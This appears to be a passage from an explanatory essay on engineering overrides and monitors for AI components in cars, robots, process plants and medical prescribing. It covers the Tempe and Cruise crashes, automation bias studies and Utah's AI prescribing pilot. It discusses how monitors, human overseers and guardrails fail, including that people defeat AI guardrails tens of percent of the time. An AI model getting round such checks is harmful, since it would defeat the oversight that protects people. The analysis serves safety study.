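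Terrosi and colleagues conclude that makers must test the AI and the monitor together after every change to the AI, which they admit is much more onerous than testing the two separately. Engineers can avoid this retesting if they have proved that the protection works whatever the AI commands, but not if they have only measured how often it worked with one version. Littlewood and Rushby's bound also still holds after retraining, with only p_A to estimate again, because it already assumes that an imperfect monitor misses every error the AI makes.

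### Guards that have to recognise things

A geometric check tests only whether something solid is in the way. Radar and laser scanners emit their own signals, so darkness hardly affects them, and conventional software can turn their readings into a distance and a closing speed. Such a check uses a different sensor and method from a camera network, and it uses no training data. These differences should reduce the covariance.

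Terrosi and colleagues' monitor, a geometric check, prevented between 54% and 76% of crashes. That is a modest result, but a car maker could probably do better, because the researchers based the software partly on a public hobby project and had to simplify the simulated scanner to save computing time.

Geometry alone can't identify every hazard. A lane that workers have closed with cones may contain nothing solid for hundreds of metres. A child standing at the kerb is not yet in the car's path. Braking hard on a motorway for an empty plastic bag might cause a crash. To handle these cases, a guard has to recognise what it detects, which at present usually requires a trained model.

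NVIDIA, which sells computers that run AI-driven safety systems, takes this argument further. In announcing a safety system for robots, it argues that traditional safety methods, developed for structured surroundings, stop working when robots leave their cages, and that AI-driven safety is the key. That claim is too broad, because a scanner that stops a robot before it reaches a solid object also works outside a cage, but NVIDIA is right about hazards that a system can't identify from geometry.

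An AI monitor may share many of the weaknesses of the AI it checks. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) proposes training a second model to predict how risky the first model's output is, so that the product can switch to another system or restrict its operation when the predicted risk is high. The second model receives the same inputs as the first. It could learn which kinds of image the first model tends to get wrong, which would help with failures that its makers have already seen. But if sunlight wipes a person out of the camera image, that person is missing from the second model's input too.

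Bloomfield and Rushby set two conditions for an AI guard: it should be diverse from the system it monitors, and demonstrably more reliable.

A guard network can be demonstrably more reliable than the network that drives the robot and still be unsuitable for driving, because guarding is an easier job. It may only have to detect whether a person is within two metres, and it can be set to stop the robot whenever the result is uncertain, though this causes extra stops. The makers still need about 3,000 representative encounters without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the guard misses fewer than one person in 1,000.

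An override with a low overall miss rate can still be a poor check on an AI if the two tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose one override misses only 1% of people overall but half of those that the navigation network misses, because both were trained on the same photographs. Another override uses a thermal camera and misses 20% of people, whether or not the navigation network detects them. The thermal override is less accurate overall, but it lets through only 20% of the navigation network's misses, compared with 50% for the first override.

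### Language models that check themselves

A robot might use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to turn a supervisor's written instructions into a plan. The cheapest guard would be the same model, instructed instead to check whether the plan is safe.

This guard almost completely fails the diversity condition, because anything the model has wrongly learned about forklifts will affect both the plan and the guard's verdict on it. The guard's different instruction may help, since recognising a bad plan is sometimes easier than avoiding one, but the makers can't assume this and would have to measure how many of the model's own dangerous plans the guard rejects. Using the same model also isn't enough to meet the condition of greater reliability.

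Bloomfield and Rushby think that products built around language models can't be dependable without some external checking. They expect much of that checking to involve more AI, but mention two other options. Conventional software can check some answers that only AI could produce. For example, a short program could confirm that a robot's planned route avoids every closed aisle, however the model produced it. For other tasks, the makers can run several copies of the model on slightly different inputs and compare the answers. This exposes answers that depend on small details of wording, but misses errors that all the copies make.

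### Cars with two driving systems

Some new cars have a learned driving system and a conventional one side by side. In January 2026, NVIDIA announced that its driving software would debut in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. The car has two stacks, or complete sets of driving software. The learned stack is "end-to-end", meaning a single model turns sensor data into a path for the car. A "parallel classical safety stack" runs alongside it to add redundancy and keep the car within defined limits. Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that this redundancy extends across sensing, planning and execution. NVIDIA describes a similar combination for the new Mercedes-Benz S-Class.

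Two stacks with such different methods should fail together less often than two copies of one network. The size of the difference depends on what the stacks share, and NVIDIA's own descriptions suggest they share a good deal.

| Layer | What NVIDIA describes | What could go wrong in both stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Rule-based safety functions that include "world model perception" | Networks fail to recognise an object |
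| Sensor software | One layer between the sensors and the driving software | A fault in that layer corrupts the data |
| Operating system | A hypervisor that isolates safety-critical functions | A fault in the hypervisor itself |
| Development | One process for training and simulation | Nobody has simulated a particular situation |

The first three rows come from NVIDIA's June 2026 account of its software for driverless taxis, so the CLA may differ in detail. The last row applies to all of NVIDIA's driving systems, according to its January announcement.

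Perception matters most, because a "classical" stack can still depend on neural networks. NVIDIA explains in its safety report that its perception software combines deep learning with traditional signal processing to build a "World Model" of the car's surroundings, running more than 20 neural networks at once. If the safety functions perceive the road in the same way, even conventional, thoroughly verified rules apply only to what the networks have recognised. An automatic brake can't respond to a pedestrian who is missing from the World Model, so nobody could then claim that the classical stack is possibly perfect.

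NVIDIA uses several defences against common-cause failures. It combines cameras, radar, laser scanners and ultrasonic sensors, and performs each major function with more than one method. Radar may detect a pedestrian that the camera networks miss. But the announcements don't specify which sensors, networks or chips the two stacks share in the CLA, so outsiders can't judge how often the stacks would fail together.

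The part that chooses between the stacks could also defeat both, as the A340's warning computer defeated a working fuel alarm. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts of the company's full driving system. If this evaluator decides which stack to trust, it needs at least as much safety evidence as the classical stack.

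NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* promises "independent safety checks" on its latest driving model. The most useful evidence of independence would be a count of the learned stack's dangerous errors on a large set of recordings, with the number that the classical stack also missed. The CLA's five-star rating from Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing body, can't provide this evidence because it rates the car as a whole. The CLA's driver, who must supervise both stacks, is a further check that doesn't depend on their software, but fog and low sun can blind a person as well as a camera.

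## When a person can override an AI component

People such as the CLA's driver, a warehouse supervisor with a stop button or a doctor who checks an AI's prescriptions can catch errors that nobody wrote a rule for. But they react more slowly than circuits, and their attention drifts when nothing has gone wrong for hours.

### Approving, taking over, stopping and reviewing

| What the person does | Warehouse example | If the person does nothing |
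|---|---|---|
| Approves each action beforehand | A supervisor confirms each route through an aisle where people are working | The robot waits |
| Takes over control | An operator steers the robot by remote control | The error continues |
| Stops the product | A worker presses the stop button | The error continues |
| Reviews afterwards | An engineer watches recordings of the day's near-misses | The error has already had its effect |

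Approving, taking over and stopping are overrides because each can keep an error from causing harm. A review comes too late to prevent the harm, but it can lower *a*, the number of dangerous AI errors per year, if somebody uses the findings to correct the AI.

Requiring approval is safest when the person is absent or distracted, but it takes the most labour, and a supervisor with 500 routes a day to approve may start approving them without looking. Stopping a vehicle is easier than taking over, because the person only has to press a button to apply the brakes, while a driver who takes over at speed has to know where the other vehicles are and how hard to steer.

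### The time a person has

To override an AI, a person must notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and do it, all before harm becomes unavoidable. Let *T* be the time from the first sign of the error until the product leaves the recoverable set, after which even a perfect response comes too late. The person can succeed only if

t_notice + t_understand + t_decide + t_act ≤ T.

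The person also needs the means to act, such as a button within reach, and the authority to use it. A worker who expects a reprimand for holding up deliveries has little authority to press the button.

Suppose a neural network is driving a car at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and fails to recognise a lorry that has stopped in its lane. Braking hard, at 6 metres per second squared, would stop the car in 52 metres. If a person were driving instead, they might see the lorry from 200 metres away, which would leave them 148 metres, or 5.9 seconds, to start braking.

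A person supervising the network has much less time. The network normally brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, so it would begin 104 metres from the lorry. Until then the car behaves as it should, so the first sign of the error is that it doesn't slow down there. Only 52 metres then remain before hard braking has to start, which makes *T* 2.1 seconds.

| Time the supervisor takes to start braking | Result |
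|---|---|
| 1.5 s | The car stops 14 metres short of the lorry |
| 2.7 s | The car hits the lorry at about 49 km/h |
| 5 s | The car hits the lorry at 90 km/h |

The supervisor could brake earlier, without waiting to see what the network does. But a supervisor who did that at every queue of traffic would in effect be driving the car.

Process plants usually allow more time. Suppose an AI controls the flow of solvent into a tank, at 2 cubic metres a minute, and fails to stop the flow. A high-level alarm sounds when the tank has room for another 60 cubic metres, so the tank will overflow in 30 minutes. The valve takes 2 minutes to close, so *T* is 28 minutes. If the operator needs 2 minutes to notice the alarm, 5 to check other instruments, 3 to decide and 10 to get a colleague to the valve, the total is 20 minutes, which leaves 8 to spare.

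If the AI has also doubled the flow, *T* falls to 13 minutes and the tank overflows. A conventional limit of 2.5 cubic metres a minute would keep *T* at 22 minutes or more, so localisation can give the operator more time.

Time to override an AI component is useless if no sign of its error reaches the operator. Before the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005, petrol flowed into a tank whose level gauge had stuck. According to *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011), by the British regulators, the control room alarms relied on the same gauge, so none sounded. A separate switch that should have shut off the flow also failed. An operator who sees the process only through the AI's own sensors is in the same position.

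The handover can also go wrong. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI should share control of a nuclear reactor only if control can pass between the AI and a person, in either direction, at acceptable risk. It cites a 2010 incident at Arkansas Nuclear One, a US power station, where the transfer of a control rod from automatic to manual control was left incomplete. The reactor's power rose to an excessive level within about 40 seconds.

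Their analysis lists ways a handover between a person and the machine can go wrong. The person may take control without knowing the state of the reactor, or during a phase that only the machine can control safely. The machine may request help too late, or stop monitoring for problems before the person has finished taking over.

### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, but the averages of individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or doing something else that needed their eyes. They were quicker if the situation was urgent or if they had already taken over once in the same experiment.

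A designer can't simply put 2.72 seconds into the time budget. It is an average, so many drivers are slower, and Zhang and colleagues found that times also varied more where the average was longer. Most of these drivers were in simulators and received an alert, whereas the driver approaching the lorry gets none because the network doesn't detect its own error. The measured time also ends at the driver's first response, which may be a poor one. Weaver and DeLucia (2022) reviewed both the speed and quality of takeovers in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, and found that drivers generally did better with more time and worse with another task to do.

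A driver who is watching the road may still fail to respond. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested 76 people in a car that drove itself almost perfectly around a test track for about half an hour, then failed to avoid an obstacle in its lane, either a stationary car or a large rubbish bag. Twenty-one people hit the obstacle even though they were looking at it. Some had expected the car to deal with it. They noticed the obstacle in time but did not understand that they had to act.

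### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US accident investigators' report, reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator in the driver's seat |
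|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", discarding her earlier positions at each change | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and starts a one-second pause without braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
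| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gently | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | | Turns the steering wheel |

The car had been travelling at about 44 mph and hit her at 39 mph. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During the pause, the system was meant to check the hazard or the operator to take over, but nothing alerted the operator that the pause had begun. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the system would not brake hard to make the collision less severe. Uber had lowered *f*, the number of unneeded interventions, by leaving emergencies to the operator.

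The police found that the car could brake at 0.92 times the acceleration due to gravity. From 44 mph it would have needed about 21 metres to stop, so braking had to start about 1.1 seconds before the impact to avoid hitting the pedestrian. The operator looked up a moment after that. An attentive operator with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds would have had to notice the pedestrian 2.6 seconds before the impact to stop in time. NTSB investigators found that visibility at the site was considerably better than the car's video suggests, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

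The operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down at the console, where her phone was. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. By then, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. The NTSB treats her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

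The car, a Volvo XC90, came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with the factory system active, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's possible movements. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the expected impact. The car avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the factory system's pedestrian braking was designed for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's actual speed. Even so, the results are strong evidence that Uber disabled a better protection than the one it relied on.

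Uber and Volvo considered Uber's driving system incompatible with the factory braking system. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no rule for which command to carry out if both systems sent one. These problems could be overcome, because after the crash Uber made the factory braking available while its own system was driving.

### Whether people notice wrong advice

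The Tempe operator could have seen the danger by looking up, but a doctor checking an AI's diagnosis has to use judgement to spot an error. Automation bias, the tendency to favour an automatic system's output over other evidence, makes this harder.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays on a standard scale and showed them suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The researchers deliberately gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the 40 X-rays in the main set.

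| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced radiologists left more than half of the wrong suggestions uncorrected. No group graded the images without suggestions, so some of the 12 images with wrong suggestions might have been hard to grade anyway. A wrong grade is also not always dangerous.

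In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. Without AI advice, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%. It fell by 11.3 percentage points with advice from a deliberately biased AI, and by 9.1 points when that AI also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its advice. The difference between the two drops was too small to show that the highlighting helped.

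Training in the use of AI doesn't solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had completed such training. All of them could consult a chatbot's recommendations on six cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others.

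In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) found the same pattern outside medicine. They had 1,372 people answer reasoning puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, with the option of asking an AI assistant secretly set to give right or wrong answers. In the first experiment, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. Later experiments added immediate feedback and payment for correct answers, which improved performance but didn't remove the effect.

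People may also get worse at the task they are supposed to take over. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI in some colonoscopies. Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before the change and 22.4% after it. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

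### How much credit engineers give an operator

Process engineers usually assume that an operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm one time in ten. IEC 61511, the functional-safety standard for process plants, allows engineers to claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for an alarm that runs through the ordinary control system. EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarms, allows them to claim up to a hundredfold reduction if they build the alarm as safety equipment, and advises against claiming more for any single operator.

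Even the tenfold credit applies only if the alarm does not depend on the equipment whose failure it reports. The operator also needs a clear, practised response, enough time to carry it out, and few enough other alarms to notice this one. *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), a widely used handbook from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, gives its most favourable figures only where the operator has about 40 minutes to respond. Britain's nuclear regulator expects safety systems to start automatically when a fault needs a response within about half an hour.

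Suppose an AI makes one dangerous error a year. If the only safeguard is an operator who fails to catch one error in ten, there will be 0.1 accidents a year on average. Adding an independent automatic trip that fails once in 100 demands would reduce this to 0.001. Smith's fault trees for military software use a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 for an operator, which is a hundred times more optimistic than the usual figure in process plants.

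None of these figures suits a person who checks an AI's advice without an alarm. The most experienced radiologists missed 54% of the wrong suggestions, which would make *q* about 0.5. A safety argument that assumed a *q* of 0.1 for them would understate the AI's contribution to risk by a factor of about five.

### Utah's staged review of AI prescriptions

In October 2026, Nolla Health began letting an AI prescribe acne treatments to adults in Utah, for a subscription that starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI works from a questionnaire and photographs of the face. It can prescribe only from a short list of skin treatments, which includes tretinoin and azelaic acid. Conventional rules either block patients or pass them to a clinician if they are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne. Some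 of these blocks depend on patients answering truthfully.

Localisation therefore provides much of the risk reduction, and physicians provide the rest in three stages. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a looser first stage than the general rules in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, but stricter timing for the later stages.

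| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription |
| 2 | A physician reviews prescriptions daily after the AI has issued them, for 500 patients | Physicians review prescriptions weekly after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | A physician reviews a sample weekly | Physicians review at least 10% monthly, and every reported harm or disagreement at once |

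Only the first stage is an override. A physician who spots a mistake at the second stage can still tell the patient to stop using a cream, which limits the harm because most of these treatments take weeks to work. The same arrangement would be much more dangerous for a drug that can cause injury with one dose.

The second stage removes the physician's approval, so moving to it requires evidence that the AI itself rarely makes a serious mistake. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires physicians to agree with the AI at least 95% of the time, and the AI to miss none of the blocks, across hundreds of cases. By the rule of three, 100 patients without a serious error would show with 95% confidence only that the serious error rate is below 3%, and 300 would show that it is below 1%.

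The agreement rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations, but the disagreements could be minor, such as a preference for an equally good cream, or serious, such as a missed pregnancy. Utah's separate pilot for repeat prescriptions, run by Doctronic, addresses this by having reviewers score each disagreement for risk, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Automation bias can also inflate agreement if physicians see the AI's choice before making their own. It would be better to have them choose a treatment first and compare afterwards, and to include some recommendations known to be wrong to see how many they catch.

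Utah has already tightened one of these tests. The Doctronic pilot covers 192 drugs, and physicians were to check its first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Spread evenly, 250 prescriptions would be little more than one per drug. The state now requires 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can advance.

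Moving to the third stage requires evidence about rare errors, which sampling is bad at finding. If physicians read 10% of prescriptions, an error of a particular kind will have occurred ten times on average by the time they see one, and it takes 22 occurrences to have a 90% chance of finding at least one. This may be acceptable for minor errors, such as prescribing a slightly unsuitable cream. For serious errors, the pilot has to rely on its blocks and on reports from patients. A severe adverse event or critical system failure returns the pilot to full physician review, and a change to the AI model arguably should too.

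Some harms don't show up in any single prescription. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. They argued that every refill calls for a fresh assessment, and that patients without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused because a physician was still checking every refill, but that answers the objection only for the first phase. Later phases would need to follow patients over time, and Utah does require them to see a clinician at intervals.

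In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla Health's medical adviser says he hopes to extend the service to 13-year-olds and sees promise in using it to treat urinary infections and influenza. Michelle Mello, a health-law professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, warns about such expansion. Good results with acne creams are weak evidence about drugs taken by mouth, so each extension should start again at the first stage.

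### When the person takes the blame

*Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues) describes how an operator can become a "liability sink", a person who takes the blame for AI outputs that they did not create and may not have understood well enough to correct. A clinician, for example, may face a claim for following wrong advice or for ignoring right advice.

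The Tempe crash shows how this can happen, although the operator was also at fault. She chose to look at the console when her job was to watch the road. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, but it was Uber that chose to use only one operator, disable the car's factory automatic braking and give no alert until a fifth of a second before impact. Blaming only the operator would have left the next operator working under the same conditions.

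Ryan and colleagues prefer to ask who is answerable for a decision, meaning who can fairly be asked to justify it. Being answerable doesn't imply deserving blame. They propose that the safety case include diagrams assigning each safety task to a person or organisation. Such a diagram for Tempe could have shown that emergency braking was assigned to someone who had no time to do it.

Utah divides responsibility by contract. Every AI prescription is issued under a named physician's licence, though by the third stage that physician may never have seen the prescription. The company must carry insurance or cover claims itself, and it may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Mello notes that the courts have not yet settled who pays when such an AI is at fault.

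Designers can also make the person's job easier. They can alert the person earlier, provide a stop control that takes no skill to use, and use cameras to check that a driver is watching the road. Attention warnings help, but people adapt to them. In a study that the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published in 2024, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot assistance for a month. They learned to respond quickly enough to keep the warnings from escalating, and went on doing other things between warnings.

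Article 14 of the EU AI Act turns some of these replies into law by requiring effective human oversight of high-risk AI. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. Under Article 26, the organisation using the AI must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

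These provisions cover most of the conditions for a successful override, but Article 14 sets no time limit and no minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch. A provider could fit a stop button that nobody can press in time. Regulators could object that such oversight is not effective, and that the measures must match the risk and the AI's autonomy. To determine whether the oversight is effective, they would need the provider to test real operators with real errors.

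### When a person and an automatic override disagree

Designers need to decide in advance whose command prevails, which nobody had done for Volvo's brake module. For a product that can safely stop, the simplest rule is that either the person or the automatic system may stop it, and neither may cancel the other's stop. Britain's nuclear regulator takes this approach in its principles, under which staff should be able to start a safety system's actions but never cancel a correct one.

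A product that cannot stop safely needs a different rule. In July 2002, two aircraft were approaching each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, conventional software that detects a coming collision and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. TCAS told the crew of a Russian airliner to climb, but an air traffic controller told them to descend, and they obeyed the controller. The other crew followed TCAS and also descended. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people aboard. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow TCAS when a controller contradicts it, because it works only if both crews comply.

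Letting people cancel an automatic override can be a mistake even if they are usually right to do so. Suppose a car brakes automatically 1,000 times, and 900 of these are needed to prevent a collision. Drivers cancel 80 of the 100 unneeded actions and 45 of the 900 needed ones, so they are right in 80 of 125 cancellations, or 64%. But if unneeded braking injures someone once in 1,000 times, cancelling prevents 0.08 injuries on average and allows 45 collisions.

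If each unneeded intervention would itself cause a crash, the override instead makes the product safer, because the same cancellations would prevent 80 crashes and allow 45. This is why pilots needed a reliable way to overrule MCAS, and why F-16 pilots can cancel a pull-up by the plane's ground collision system.

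## Does limiting the AI component make the product safer?

Letting pilots overrule an automatic system could have saved lives on the 737 MAX and would cost lives on aircraft whose pilots must obey TCAS. Limits on an AI component can also help or harm. The argument that they make a product safer has four premises:

1. Nobody can assure the AI component to the level the product needs.
2. Engineers can assure the override to that level.
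3. When the override acts, the product can reach a safe state in time.
4. Most of the AI's benefit survives the limits.

If the AI component can be assured without limits, their drawbacks may outweigh their benefits. An override that can't itself be assured gives false confidence, and if the product can't reach a safe state, intervening replaces one danger with another. If the AI was preventing accidents, limiting it may bring them back.

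### The case for limiting the AI

Winther and Fredriksen argue that safety is never the main function of a new product. A car, for example, exists to carry people, and its designers have to manage safety along the way. In their view, engineers usually want AI for the main function, so they can use it there and leave safety to conventional parts.

The alternative is to hold the AI to the same standard as any other safety-critical software. Winther and Fredriksen see three ways to attempt this: choose a kind of AI that engineers can analyse, restrict what the AI may learn, or restrict what it may output. All three make the AI less capable, so Winther and Fredriksen recommend looking first for a design that reduces the need to trust the AI.

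Bloomfield and Rushby add that a product's purpose determines which harms are possible, and therefore how dependable the product has to be. A score for the AI model alone can't show how dependable that is. They want regulators to require external monitoring, separation and fail-safe mechanisms in high-risk products, and they tell engineers to "stop trying to align AI models in pursuit of Safe AI".

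This is a strong argument because it doesn't depend on an estimate of how good the AI is. If all four premises hold, the product stays safe even if the AI is bad, or if a good AI is replaced by a newer version. But the standard examples, nuclear reactors and railway signals, suit the argument unusually well, because simple instruments can detect most of the dangers and it is usually safe to shut down the reactor or stop the trains.

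### What assuring the AI itself involves

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, to build the evidence that Bloomfield and Rushby consider so hard to get. It has six stages, which the makers repeat as they learn more. For a network that helps the warehouse robot avoid people, they would

1. define what the network does in the robot and which safety requirements it has to meet;
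2. turn those into requirements on the network, such as how often it must detect a person at 5 metres, and in how dim a light;
3. show that the training and test data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced;
4. justify the choice of model and how they trained it;
5. have the network verified independently of the people who trained it;
6. test it inside the robot, with the real cameras and computer.

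Applying AMLAS produces a structured argument with evidence for each claim. The process can catch serious mistakes, such as training data with no pictures of people crouching. But verification still relies largely on testing, so AMLAS is still limited by what testing can show.

AMLAS also starts after someone has decided how much the product will depend on the network. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) places AMLAS inside a larger safety case that covers redundancy, monitoring and human oversight. If a scanner circuit catches most of the network's errors, the requirement in AMLAS's first stage can be looser. Limiting the AI and assuring it are therefore less opposed than Bloomfield and Rushby suggest.

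The car industry's own specification, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts existing automotive safety methods to AI, with similar attention to requirements, data and evidence. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* describes a framework for whole-system arguments published by York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy. These documents set out what engineers should argue, but they aren't evidence that any particular AI is safe.

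### What such assurance has achieved

The published examples are fairly modest. Winther and Fredriksen cite a safety case made with AMLAS for a satellite system that detects wildfires. If the system misses a fire, the warning is delayed, but the system controls nothing dangerous.

The AI Clinician recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* describes how researchers defined four clinical hazards with the help of medical experts and looked for unsafe recommendations in hospital records. The AI made fewer hazardous decisions than the clinicians had in three of the four scenarios, with no clear difference in the fourth. The researchers then retrained it with safety constraints, which improved it further. This is good evidence about the four known hazards, but it provides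 little information about hazards the experts didn't think of. The study also didn't test the AI's advice by using it to treat patients.

Technical obstacles remain for the most demanding uses. According to the National Academies, mathematical proofs about neural networks cover only narrow classes of disturbance, such as small changes to an image's pixels, and don't scale to large networks. The best networks still got little more than 70% right on a well-known test of resistance to deliberately misleading images. McDermid and colleagues, who favour assuring AI, accept that safety engineering is struggling to keep up with the AI vision in self-driving cars.

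Whether the first premise holds depends on the level required. The retinal screening system IDx-DR needed to be about as good as a reasonable screening test, and a trial with 900 patients could show that it was. No trial could show that a system meets a limit of one failure in a billion hours. Many products fall between these extremes, and their makers may be able to assure the AI well enough if a conventional safeguard lowers the level the AI must meet.

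### Which overrides engineers can assure

Engineers can assure an override that only measures something, such as distance, pressure or speed. It is much less certain that they can assure one that has to recognise what it detects, since it may need AI of its own.

The National Academies explain why a detector that only flags unfamiliar inputs, so that the product can stop, is also unreliable. A network learns only the features that its training task requires. Suppose a network can distinguish people from shelves by height and outline alone. A person lying on the floor under a sheet may differ from both in ways the network never learned to represent, so the detector may not flag them as unfamiliar.

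Guardrails for general-purpose AI are even further from what engineers expect of an override. McDermid and colleagues note that people trying to defeat them can succeed tens of percent of the time, whereas a safety engineer may aim for one unsafe failure in a million operations. They add that whether the higher figure matters depends on the context. A guardrail that fails one time in five might be acceptable if three other barriers would also have to fail, provided that the same trick doesn't defeat them all.

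### Products that have to keep going

Some products can't be made safe by switching them off. They have to keep operating until they reach what McDermid calls a "minimum risk state" in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019). A car may need a few tens of seconds to slow down and reach the side of the road, and a ship may need several days to reach port. McDermid considers this kind of protection the hardest to assure, because the product must keep working safely while part of it is faulty.

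The time matters because the backup can make mistakes of its own. If it makes dangerous errors at a rate of μ per hour and has to run for *t* hours, the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−μ*t*).

The table applies this to a backup that makes one dangerous error in 100 hours.

| Product | Illustrative time to reach a safer state | Chance of a dangerous error on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot braking | 1 second | 1 in 360,000 |
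| Car pulling over | 30 seconds | 1 in 12,000 |
| Airliner diverting to another airport | 3 hours | 1 in 34 |
| Ship returning to port | 3 days | about 1 in 2 |

To match the car's figure, the ship's backup could make only one dangerous error in 864,000 hours, or about 99 years. Proving that might be as hard as proving the AI safe. McDermid's alternative is for the ship to hold its position and wait for a crew.

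On a motorway, the backup's job is difficult even though it is short. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) can stop in its lane in 10 seconds by braking at 3 metres per second squared, but it is then stationary in fast traffic. To reach the hard shoulder from the middle lane, the backup must find a gap, judge how fast other cars are coming up behind and steer across. A backup that can do all this is much of a self-driving system, and probably needs AI to recognise what is around it. Designers can make the job easier by keeping the car in the lane next to the shoulder, so that pulling over takes only one move. They would also have to exclude roads without a shoulder.

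An aircraft needs its backup for much longer than a car does, but conventional software can handle more of the task. Garmin's Autoland, which US regulators first approved for a small aircraft in 2020, can choose an airport, fly there and land if the pilot is incapacitated. It has stored maps of terrain and runways, and air traffic controllers can move other aircraft out of its way, whereas nobody can clear a motorway for a car at 30 seconds' notice.

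### The Cruise crash of October 2023

A crash in San Francisco shows how a fallback can itself cause harm. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the car steered right and braked hard but still hit her, then stopped.

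Cruise had programmed two main responses to a collision, which were to stay put or to pull over out of traffic. The software chose between them based on factors such as what the car had hit, where the car had been hit and how severe the impact seemed. It wrongly classified this crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over with the woman underneath.

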